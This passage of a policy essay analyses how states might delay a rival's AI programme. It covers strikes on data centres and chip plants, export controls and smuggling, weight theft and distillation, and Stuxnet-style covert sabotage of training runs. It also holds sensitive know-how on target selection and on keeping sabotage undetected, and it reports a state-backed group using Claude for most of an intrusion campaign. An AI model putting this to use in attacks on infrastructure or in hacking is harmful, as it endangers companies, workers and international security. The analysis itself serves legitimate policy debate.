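Even that limit would loosen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price can fall because chips get cheaper or because developers teach small models to imitate large ones, but neither much reduces the compute needed to train the original large model. Even a 900-fold fall is therefore weak evidence of how soon a country could repeat a ruined training run. It is better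 evidence of how many AI workers the country could run on its surviving chips. Epoch AI estimates that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### A model of attacks on American and Chinese compute

A quantitative model published in 2026 combines most of these effects. It calculates when a country would reach a milestone, such as an AI better than the best human AI researchers or a full superintelligence, then repeats the calculation with some of the country's compute removed to find the delay. The model assumes a level of effective compute that the country would need to train such an AI. It takes its figures for the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and uses data on known chip clusters to estimate each country's share and how that share is divided among sites. Another model, from the forecasting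 group AI Futures Project, is used to turn compute into algorithmic progress.

The attacks fall into three classes. A minimal attack hits either the largest data centres or the plants that make and package advanced chips. A medium attack hits both. A maximal attack also keeps destroying new compute as it comes online, at a rate of 90% every month after an initial loss of 90%.

In the model, hitting only the data centres causes very little delay, even when it destroys 90% of the country's compute, because new chips soon replace those lost. Hitting chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. So few plants make and package the most advanced chips that losing them would, by the author's estimate, remove more than 90% of future compute for years. The medium attack hits both existing chips and chip production. It does not raise the peak delay much, but its effect lasts longer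 because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. The maximal attack works much better than any of these.

The simple example from earlier shows the same pattern. The table gives the position two years after each attack, assuming the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The last column also assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year whatever happens, which is generous to the defender.

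| What the attacker destroys | Behind in chips | Behind in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips | 2 months | 1 month |
| 90% of new production for two years | 18 months | 8 months |
| Both | 30 months | 14 months |
| Both, and 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 49 months | 22 months |

Overall, the author expects a physical attack on compute to delay a rival by roughly one to five years. In the scenarios, an attack during the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. The state described in the previous section, which wanted to hold its rival back for five years, would therefore need between one and five successful attacks, and each would be a large operation. The author conservatively counts several dozen targets, including data centres and chip plants, and a single site may contain several buildings that must be disabled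 separately. That is fewer than the hundreds of targets Mazarr expects, but far more than the handful that would make an attack look limited.

Attacks on chip production work best early, when most of the chips a rival will need do not exist yet. But at that stage there is little evidence that anyone is close to building something dangerous. By the time powerful models provide that evidence, the rival has already installed most of the compute it needs, and the attacker has to go after data centres instead.

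Such an attack is also hard to limit to one country. Taiwan's plants mainly supply the United States, but China also relies on imported and smuggled chips, so a Chinese attack on the American supply would damage China's own programme. An American attack on the same plants would hold back American AI much more than Chinese AI. A state might accept the harm to its own AI if it wanted everyone to slow down, but not if it wanted to stay ahead.

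The author considers a Chinese attack on American compute almost infeasible, since China would have to destroy many more sites with forces less able to reach them. This matters for Delaney's view that a six-month delay is enough for China to succeed. In the model, several dozen successful strikes can cause that delay, but it is unclear whether China could carry them out, and it might prefer covert means that cause a shorter delay.

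An advocate of denial could still find these results encouraging. Three years might be long enough to negotiate an agreement or improve one's own defences, and a government that otherwise expects to be dominated by its rival may value that time highly. The author is more pessimistic, because after an attack the defender would probably move its AI work into hardened sites under military control and prioritise whatever would defeat the attacker next time.

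### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A government under attack can also change who uses the chips it has left. In the model, the defender gives 90% of the country's surviving and new compute to its leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. After some of the lightest attacks, the company ends up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into creating the AI project that China feared.

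Suppose the leading company uses 15% of the country's chips before the attack. In the model, 37% of such a company's compute is assumed to serve customers, which would leave about 9% of the national total for its own research. The attack then destroys 90% of the country's chips. If the government gives the company nine-tenths of what remains, the company has 9% of the original total, about as much as its researchers had before.

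The 15% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the company had been using 40% of the country's chips, about 25% would have gone to research, and the same transfer would leave research with little more than a third of that. So nationalisation helps most when a country's chips are spread among many users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* confirms that they are now, but estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If the leading companies keep gaining share, a government will have fewer chips left to reassign.

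Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so an American government could take over much of it by giving orders to these five companies. But it would be taking chips away from paying customers, perhaps including its own armed forces. The surviving chips would also come from different makers and sit in different buildings, which would make it hard to use them all for one training run. In the model, the transfer happens in the same month as the attack, which seems optimistic.

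The delay also depends on what the defender would have done without an attack. The author thinks the fears that lead one state to attack would lead the other to nationalise anyway. If the defender would have centralised its chips regardless, the transfer does not make up for the damage, and the attacker gets the full delay. A government can centralise its chips only once, so one that does it early has no such reserve later.

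### Spreading chips across many sites

A government can also disperse its chips before any attack, but how widely it can do so depends on what the chips are used for. Training is hard to disperse because, after each batch of data, the chips have to combine their corrections to the model's weights before they can continue. Chips inside a data centre do this over very fast connections, while distant sites have to share much slower ones.

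A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of corrections at every training step, which the sites must exchange. A link that carries one terabit a second needs roughly 16 seconds to send them, and the chips may have finished their share of the next step long before then. Engineers can build faster links, compress the corrections, or let each site work alone for many steps before comparing results. Comparing every 100 steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold, but the sites' versions of the model drift apart between comparisons, which can make training less efficient. Companies publish little about how well these methods work at the largest scale, so outsiders cannot tell how many sites a frontier training run could be split across today.

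Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes frontier training as needing massive clusters, but adds that research and the everyday use of models appear to account for a growing share of spending on compute. Both are much easier to disperse, because they consist largely of jobs that can run almost independently. An attack on a country's biggest sites would therefore interrupt its largest training runs, but much of its research would continue. If AI systems take over that research, the work an attacker most wants to stop will increasingly be able to run in many ordinary data centres.

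### Which way the assumptions push the results

The 2026 model starts from the share of a country's compute that an attack destroys, and assumes that the attack succeeds. Real attacks can fail, so in this respect the model overstates the delay an attacker should expect. The wartime attacks discussed later provide some evidence on a separate question, how much of a data centre a real strike disables.

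Its assumption about the defender, by contrast, tends to understate the delay. The model assumes that the defender spends whatever it takes to keep building on the original schedule. The author admits that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for buildings that another state has just shown it will bomb, though a government might step in. The model also leaves out the effects on the workforce. Engineers might refuse to work at a likely target, or emigrate, and a company that had lost its main site might take months to reorganise. All of this would lengthen the delay, perhaps by a lot. But the attack might also convince a hesitant government that AI was worth a much larger effort than it had planned, a reaction that also comes up in arguments about attacks on nuclear reactors. In that case the model overstates the delay.

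For China, the author starts with about 14% of the world's compute and lowers it to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States will have partly cut off legal imports, smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. A smaller share means fewer Chinese sites to destroy and a slower Chinese programme, so the 9% figure probably makes China look easier to hold back than it is. Recent events give some reason to doubt that China's share will fall that far. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China is also well placed to power replacements, since, according to Dotterrer, it has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity and that capacity is growing much faster.

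The assumption with the largest effect is probably the intelligence explosion. In the model, AI systems speed up AI research so much that better algorithms soon make up for missing chips. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year after AI takes over all of a company's AI research. At that pace, a tenfold loss of computing power would equal two months of progress, though the attack would also slow progress by destroying many of the chips that run the AI researchers.

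If there is no intelligence explosion, the model underestimates the delays, and an attack on chip production could delay a rival by more than five years. But there would also be less reason to attack. In a reply to critics published by AI Frontiers, defenders of MAIM call an intelligence recursion the most plausible path to AI dominance. A government that expects one has the strongest motive to destroy its rival's chips, but must also expect the shortest delay from doing so.

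A rival whose work is stopped but whose chips survive could resume with more computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 model of pauses in AI development, covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, compute keeps accumulating during a pause, so a developer that pauses has more of it at each later level than it would have had otherwise. The same would happen to a rival if a hacker ruined its training run. If the hardware was unharmed and deliveries continued, the rival could start again after a year with two and a half times as many chips.

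## Denial without open attack: export controls, theft and covert sabotage

Bombing destroys chips a rival already has, but new deliveries soon replace them. An export control reduces those deliveries, so its effect starts at zero and grows. The table uses the earlier example of a country whose stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and compares an attack that destroys half the stock with an export control that starts the same day and blocks half of all new chips.

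| | Behind schedule on the day | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack destroys half the existing chips | 9 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| A control keeps out half of all new chips | 0 | 5 months | 7 months |

After about nine months, the export control is causing the longer delay. It eventually holds the country nine months behind for as long as it lasts, or about four months behind if algorithms also improve threefold a year. Because this requires no attack on anyone's territory, export controls are the best case for denial without war, provided a government can keep half the chips out.

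### The chokepoints in chip production

Governments can hope to keep advanced chips from a rival because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips AI developers buy, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of equipment that can print the finest circuit patterns. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors. Because companies throughout this chain use American technology, the US government claims authority over many chips made abroad. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have joined it in restricting chipmaking machines.

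Without the best machines, Chinese manufacturers need more steps to make each chip and must discard more of their output. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, trails Nvidia in both performance per chip and number of chips produced. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the two and find that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's products to improve greatly by 2030 but think the company is unlikely to catch up, because the controls limit its main ways of expanding.

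### The rules in December 2026

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but since January it has considered, case by case, applications to export the H200, an older Nvidia chip that is still powerful. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume.

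AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing itself had not approved large-scale imports. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of the home market. The delay holds back Chinese AI companies in the short run, but over time a protected market gives Huawei money and customers and weakens any American threat to cut off supplies. If Beijing were convinced that the next year or two of AI would decide which country dominates, it would probably have let the chips in, so the delay is some evidence that it is not convinced.

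A Chinese company can also rent time on a chip in another country instead of importing one. On 19 November a new American rule restricted this practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

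"Significant" means more than 12 million points on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. By comparison, the largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Linked sites count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

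The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. These countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to the rule as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

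### How much smuggling undoes

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had never before acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

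Estimates of the scale of smuggling rely heavily on mismatched trade records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch with Taiwan, with China reporting 75 times as much server trade by value as Taiwan does. They concede that much of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it sent them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But machines reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that they are AI servers.

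Nanos and colleagues conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that comes to about a million chips. They sell data on the chip industry and keep some of their evidence private, so outsiders can check only part of this estimate.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, perfect enforcement could eventually cut that compute by about half. By the arithmetic above, this would set China back nine months in chips or four months in effective compute. It would also lower China's share of the world's AI compute from about 14% to 7%. In the 2026 model of attacks on compute, the share falls to 9%, an assumption that looks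 more plausible since the November rule.

The rule has already frightened legitimate businesses. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related data centres. But smugglers will look for other routes, and Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are already the largest source.

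Washington also has to weigh enforcement against diplomacy. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ABC News reports. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls robustly, and expects Washington to settle somewhere in between. If the government relaxes a control whenever it wants a trade agreement, that control will not hold a rival back for a decade.

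The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. The Asia Society estimated that the best Chinese models were two to three months behind the best American ones, but Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that they may fall up to nine months behind. He attributes this partly to export controls and partly to a crackdown on copying from American models. Even if the controls caused the whole nine-month gap, that would be a modest result for four years of effort. A defender of the controls could answer that China might otherwise be level or ahead, given its engineers and electricity supply, so the gap understates what the controls have achieved, but nobody can observe that alternative. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Chinese developers have also shifted to competing in other ways, partly because of such constraints,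 so a gap in the most capable models may not show how useful their AI is.

### Why controls buy only a window of time

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, gives a general explanation of why such controls weaken. In its model, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. After a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost falls because hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth having. The authorities are willing to let some of them have it but must hold back the rest, so enforcement takes more work every year even if the policy never changes. The controls fail if enforcement requires more than the authorities can sustain.

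A control that raises the cost of a capability delays when an actor can afford it. If the cost would otherwise fall by a factor of r each year and the control multiplies it by k, the delay is ln k / ln r years. If the cost falls threefold a year, the rate at which Dotterrer says algorithms improve, doubling it delays the actor by about eight months, and raising it tenfold delays the actor by just over two years. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Sytsma, but they show why even a severe control causes only a limited delay when costs are falling fast.

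Sytsma also argues that a government can lengthen this window by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Watching a few chip plants costs about the same whether ten organisations want the chips or ten thousand. Checking every customer of every data centre gets more expensive with each new customer, and the November rule depends heavily on such checks. One of the bills before the Senate would have the Commerce Department track the chips themselves. If the tracking worked automatically, it might cost less per customer than investigating who owns each company.

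The framework fits a great power less well than smaller actors. Sytsma finds that raising costs mainly changes the decisions of actors for whom the capability is barely worth the price. A Chinese government that wanted superintelligence would pay many times the market price, so controls could limit the number of chips it gets but would not end its interest. Sytsma recommends using the time gained by controls to build defences and to restrict the other things an actor needs before it can do harm with AI. This could work well against a terrorist group that has a capable model but no laboratory. China already has laboratories, factories and an army, so a state that delays China's AI has to find some other use for the time.

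Cold War experience fits this account. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. According to American Action Forum, a policy institute, the controls slowed those countries' technological development but did not stop them from getting the technology.

### Stealing a model

A state that steals a rival's weights gets the results of a training run without paying for it. The owner keeps its copy and can go on working, so theft can reduce the owner's lead but does not keep the owner's capability below a dangerous level.

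Theft may be enough for a state afraid of being dominated. If it is nine months behind and steals the leader's newest model, it catches up for the moment. But the theft doesn't delay the leader's next model, and a state with a tenth of the leader's chips cannot train an equivalent, so it has to keep stealing to stay level. It can also run only about a tenth as many copies of the stolen model, which matters a great deal if the copies are doing AI research.

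Theft does not help if the danger is that someone will lose control of an AI, because two states then have the dangerous model instead of one. It could still make open conflict less likely, because a government that is confident it can steal whatever its rival builds has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. The government loses that reassurance if the rival secures its model weights perfectly.

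Distillation achieves part of what theft does without a break-in. A developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* summarises a paper in which Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have kept up through distillation and loopholes in the export controls, not through independent innovation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in this explanation. But the two methods do support each other, because a company that learns from a finished model needs fewer chips of its own.

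Restricting access to models is difficult because so many people use them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, citing a possible way around the safeguards against hacking. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin, an academic at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, an analyst at the firm Four Corners Analysis, call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. They argue that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading. The November rule also removed a separate export classification for model weights, introduced in January 2025, that the government had already said it would not enforce.

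### Stuxnet

The best-known case of covert sabotage by software took place at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that sustains a nuclear reaction. Malicious software called Stuxnet made some of the centrifuges fail while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. In a chapter of *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, Morton describes Stuxnet as the most sophisticated malware found until then and the centrepiece of a covert American campaign code-named Olympic Games. American officials later told the New York Times that Israel had helped to develop Stuxnet.

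The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In June 2010 a security company in Belarus found the software, which by then had spread far beyond Natanz. That November, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that the software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

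Estimates of the delay vary widely. Officials in the Obama administration put it at 18 months to two years. A 2013 article by Ivanka Barzashka in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the period of the attacks. By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly twice as many as before. Both accounts could be true, because the officials were comparing Iran's progress with what they thought it would have achieved without the attacks. But if the programme kept growing during the sabotage, the sabotage did not deny Iran the technology.

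Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argues that cyber weapons give stronger states a slight additional advantage over weaker ones. Many people had taken Stuxnet as proof that software would let weak states attack strong ones cheaply and anonymously. In his view, turning software into a weapon against a particular plant is so complicated that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assume. Lindsay also thought that states find cyber operations most attractive when fear of the consequences already deters them from something more violent.

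### What secret sabotage could do to an AI programme

Stuxnet did limited damage partly because its makers wanted to keep it secret. Centrifuges at Natanz broke down often anyway, so a few extra failures looked like poor engineering. If most of the plant had failed in one night, the Iranians would have started looking for a saboteur.

A covert attack on an AI programme faces the same limit. Chips fail and software has faults in any large training run, so a saboteur might be able to waste a tenth of a rival's computing power, about the share of centrifuges that Iran had to replace, without arousing suspicion. If the rival's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, losing a tenth of it puts the rival six weeks behind, or less than three weeks if better algorithms are also counted. Wasting a tenth every month would keep the rival that far behind but would not lengthen the delay. To cause a six-month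 delay, the saboteur would have to waste over a third of the computing power, even leaving out better algorithms, and engineers would probably notice.

A saboteur could do better by ruining a single important training run in a way the developer doesn't discover until the end. The rival might then lose the whole length of the run, perhaps three months. But developers test a model throughout training, so they have many chances to notice a problem and go back to a saved copy.

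Suspicion of sabotage might do more harm than the damage itself. According to the same American officials, the Iranians came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to watch the centrifuges and report by radio. An AI company that found a saboteur's work would have to recheck its code and data, and perhaps its staff, before trusting its next model. That could take months, and the delay is probably the best argument for covert sabotage. But the company would also end up with better security.

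Once sabotage is discovered, the method usually stops working too. After researchers published their analyses of Stuxnet, software companies fixed the flaws it had relied on, and operators of similar equipment knew what to look for. An old method may still work against operators who are slow to make repairs, but a leading AI developer that has just been attacked is unlikely to be one of them. A campaign of ten six-month delays would therefore need close to ten different methods, each ready when the previous one failed.

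The need for secrecy also makes covert sabotage awkward as a deterrent. A state can prove that it has a way into the rival's data centres by revealing the method, but the rival will then block it. If the state keeps the method secret, the rival has to take its word. A general reputation for skill at hacking would help, but the rival still would not know whether its own defences were good enough.

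### Whether a lead in AI gives a state better covert weapons

AI might remove some of the difficulties that Lindsay described. Much of a complicated cyber operation consists of reading code, finding flaws and writing software, which AI models now do well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that the American government considered a commercial model's hacking abilities serious enough to justify shutting foreigners out.

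Anthropic's report describes espionage, which is easier than sabotage because a spy only has to get in and copy something. A saboteur also needs to know how a particular system works, what will break it, and how to keep the damage within the intended limits. The makers of Stuxnet had detailed knowledge of Natanz and tested the software on centrifuges like Iran's. AI can speed up the programming, but it cannot easily supply facts that nobody has collected about a closed building.

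The case also shows that a country's lead in AI can benefit others, since the group was working for one country and using another's product. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, so a state ahead in AI can expect its advantage from any one generation of models to last only months, unless it keeps its best models secret and secure.

Defenders can use the same models to search their own code. They can examine the whole system openly, while an intruder sees only part of it, and repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker. But repairs take time, especially in power and cooling equipment that a data centre cannot easily shut down, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly the defender acts on what its AI finds, so old industrial plants will do badly and well-run software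 companies should do better.

The target in this case is an AI developer, with some of the best models in the world and engineers who know how to use them. If the United States led China by nine months, American hackers might have a real advantage over a Chinese laboratory, though a smaller one than they would have over a power company. China's position would be worse, because it would be attacking companies defended by stronger AI than its own.

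This is a problem for MAIM, which requires a lagging state to be able to sabotage the leader, preferably without missiles. If Lindsay is right that cyber weapons favour the strong, the lagging state is the least likely to succeed with them, even though it has the most reason to use them. It may still have spies and dishonest employees, whose access does not depend on having better AI. If those fail too, it has to choose between accepting the leader's advantage and using open force.

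## Deciding when a rival's programme has become dangerous

A state that turns to open force against a rival's AI has to decide when to attack as well as what to attack. Its task is narrow only if it can tell which activity to stop and when. Otherwise it has to guess, or attack everything that might be dangerous.

Evidence about whether a programme is dangerous improves with time, but an attack has less effect as the rival installs its chips and gets closer to a finished model. Suppose 100 AI programmes look alike at an early stage and ten will become dangerous. A state can attack all 100 immediately or wait for evidence to show which ones are dangerous. The table is based on illustrative delays and on the assumption that the evidence never makes a dangerous programme look safe.

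| How sure the state is when it attacks | Number of attacks | Needless attacks | Delay to each dangerous programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 5 years |
| 40% | 25 | 15 | 2 years |
| 90% | 11 | 1 | 6 months |

By waiting until it is 90% sure, the state avoids nearly all needless attacks, but six months may be too short to negotiate an agreement or build a defence. A real state faces only one or two rivals, so these numbers are probabilities for it. If it attacks when 40% sure, the programme it hits would probably never have become dangerous.

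How sure a state needs to be before acting against a rival's programme depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A government can reasonably impose export controls if it sees a 10% chance that the programme is dangerous, because needless controls lose it some sales and goodwill. It will want to be much surer before ordering a missile strike, because a needless strike might start a war. By the time it is that sure, a strike will achieve less. It may also still be wrong, as governments have been about weapons programmes in Iraq and China.

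### Drawing a red line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets three conditions for a red line meant to deter a rival. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to detect a crossing and explain clearly where the line is. A nuclear launch, for example, meets all three conditions.

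In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object that AI progress has no event comparable to a launch. They ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved towards superintelligence gradually. They call this a "salami slicing problem" because a rival can advance in steps, each too small to justify an attack.

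Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that automated AI research is a usable threshold. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI entirely on its own. This threshold is at least defined by an activity, unlike "AGI", which they also consider too vague to shape a rival's expectations.

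But a rival could get much of the benefit of automated research without crossing a line at full automation. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the research work in almost no time, and humans do the remaining tenth at their usual pace. The research then goes ten times as fast, the same speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate an intelligence recursion. The developer could still truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. If AI did 99% of the work, the speed-up would be a hundredfold. A shortage of chips would make these speed-ups smaller in practice, but they could still be large. A line at "mostly automated" would catch more programmes, but the two sides would argue about how to measure the share of work done by AI.

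Wildeford and Delaney therefore seem right that AI progress has no natural stopping point. Governments can still draw a line, as they do when they set speed limits. But because progress is gradual, the rival can go right up to the line, and the threatening state needs fairly precise information to know whether the rival has crossed it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. They point out that American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people with vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could clarify an ambiguous line through continuing talks. If the talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show that the rival had crossed it.

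The power grid is a weaker precedent than it looks, because rivals may have left it alone for other reasons and everyone would notice if it went down. The only uncertainty is how the threatening state would respond to a given amount of damage. The same is true of Taiwan, Abecassis's example of deliberate ambiguity, since a Chinese invasion would be obvious. With automated research, the threatening state might be unsure both where the line was and whether the rival had crossed it. Courts can interpret "reasonable" after hearing the evidence, but no court does this for the United States and China. A rival would also learn nothing about the line from early sabotage that was covert and looked like a run of faulty chips.

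Still, Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can deter. A company considering full automation may hold back if it thinks there is a fair chance that someone will wreck its data centres. But if the company goes ahead anyway, an official deciding whether to attack needs a clearer test of whether the time has come.

### How much time a recursion would leave

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion might also run too fast for anyone to stop. He argues that a state that waits for such AI systems to start work is reacting at the last possible moment. He worries that the "breakout" distance, a nuclear arms control term for the gap between a permitted activity and a weapon, could be short. Here the permitted activity might be AI that writes software on its own, and the weapon a cyberattack that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

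Hendrycks and Khoja take Abecassis to mean that a recursion would lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections allow months to years, which they think would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

Several months might be enough for a state that had already placed hackers in the right networks and settled who would give the order. A state that still had to notice the recursion and convince its leaders would have too little time. If research goes ten times as fast as usual, the rival makes two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in the three months it takes to confirm a report, and a strike would not erase most of that knowledge. If a recursion took years, Hendrycks and Khoja would clearly be right on this point. But nobody has observed one, so both sides of the debate are relying on forecasts. A cautious government would probably plan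 for the faster ones, and would then be tempted to attack before the recursion began, on weaker evidence.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering compute into large data centres. Other states can see both activities, which come well before anything dangerous. But the United States and China both passed any such line long ago, so a threat would have to make them give up data centres they already have. An early line also puts the state enforcing it in the first row of the table, where most of the programmes it would attack are harmless.

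Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a recursion may prove too close to superintelligence to serve as the line. They say inspections and other transparency measures could then support earlier lines. Abecassis finds the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give a state leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the state cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line that the threat depends on. He thinks a state might have to threaten targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which he says appears to be unprecedented.

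Espionage offers a partial solution to this circular problem. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", so a capable intelligence service might learn about a recursion from the company's own files. Those files would be much better evidence than satellite pictures, but they would be accessible only while security stayed lax, and a government that expected sabotage would have good reason to improve it.

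### What an outsider can see

Jason Ross Arnold, another critic of MAIM, argues that states cannot observe a rival's progress well and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this makes conflict more likely, but say it would be true of any race to superintelligence, even without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their policy, which includes measures to improve visibility, but it does not make denial any easier, because a state that cannot see what its rival is doing still has difficulty choosing a target.

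Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might watch a rival's programme develop in the open and still misjudge how dangerous its AI was. According to Abecassis, developers themselves have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic was writing mainly for the public and for governments that can pass laws requiring these companies to disclose more, which a hostile government cannot do.

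A data centre also does many things at once. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe stress two properties that affect how easily states can monitor a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, and integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missiles in fixed silos are large and have one purpose, so other states can count them. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

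In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this work to AI compute and places compute between the two. Daley notes that a large cluster of chips is easy to find because it needs power, cooling and a great deal of equipment. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To learn whether a training run has passed an agreed size, a monitor might need to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing.

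Automated research may be even harder to detect than a training run. Thousands of AI agents writing code for the next model would probably look much the same from outside as thousands writing code for paying customers. The company could switch chips from one job to the other without moving any equipment, so an attacker relying on satellites would see no change.

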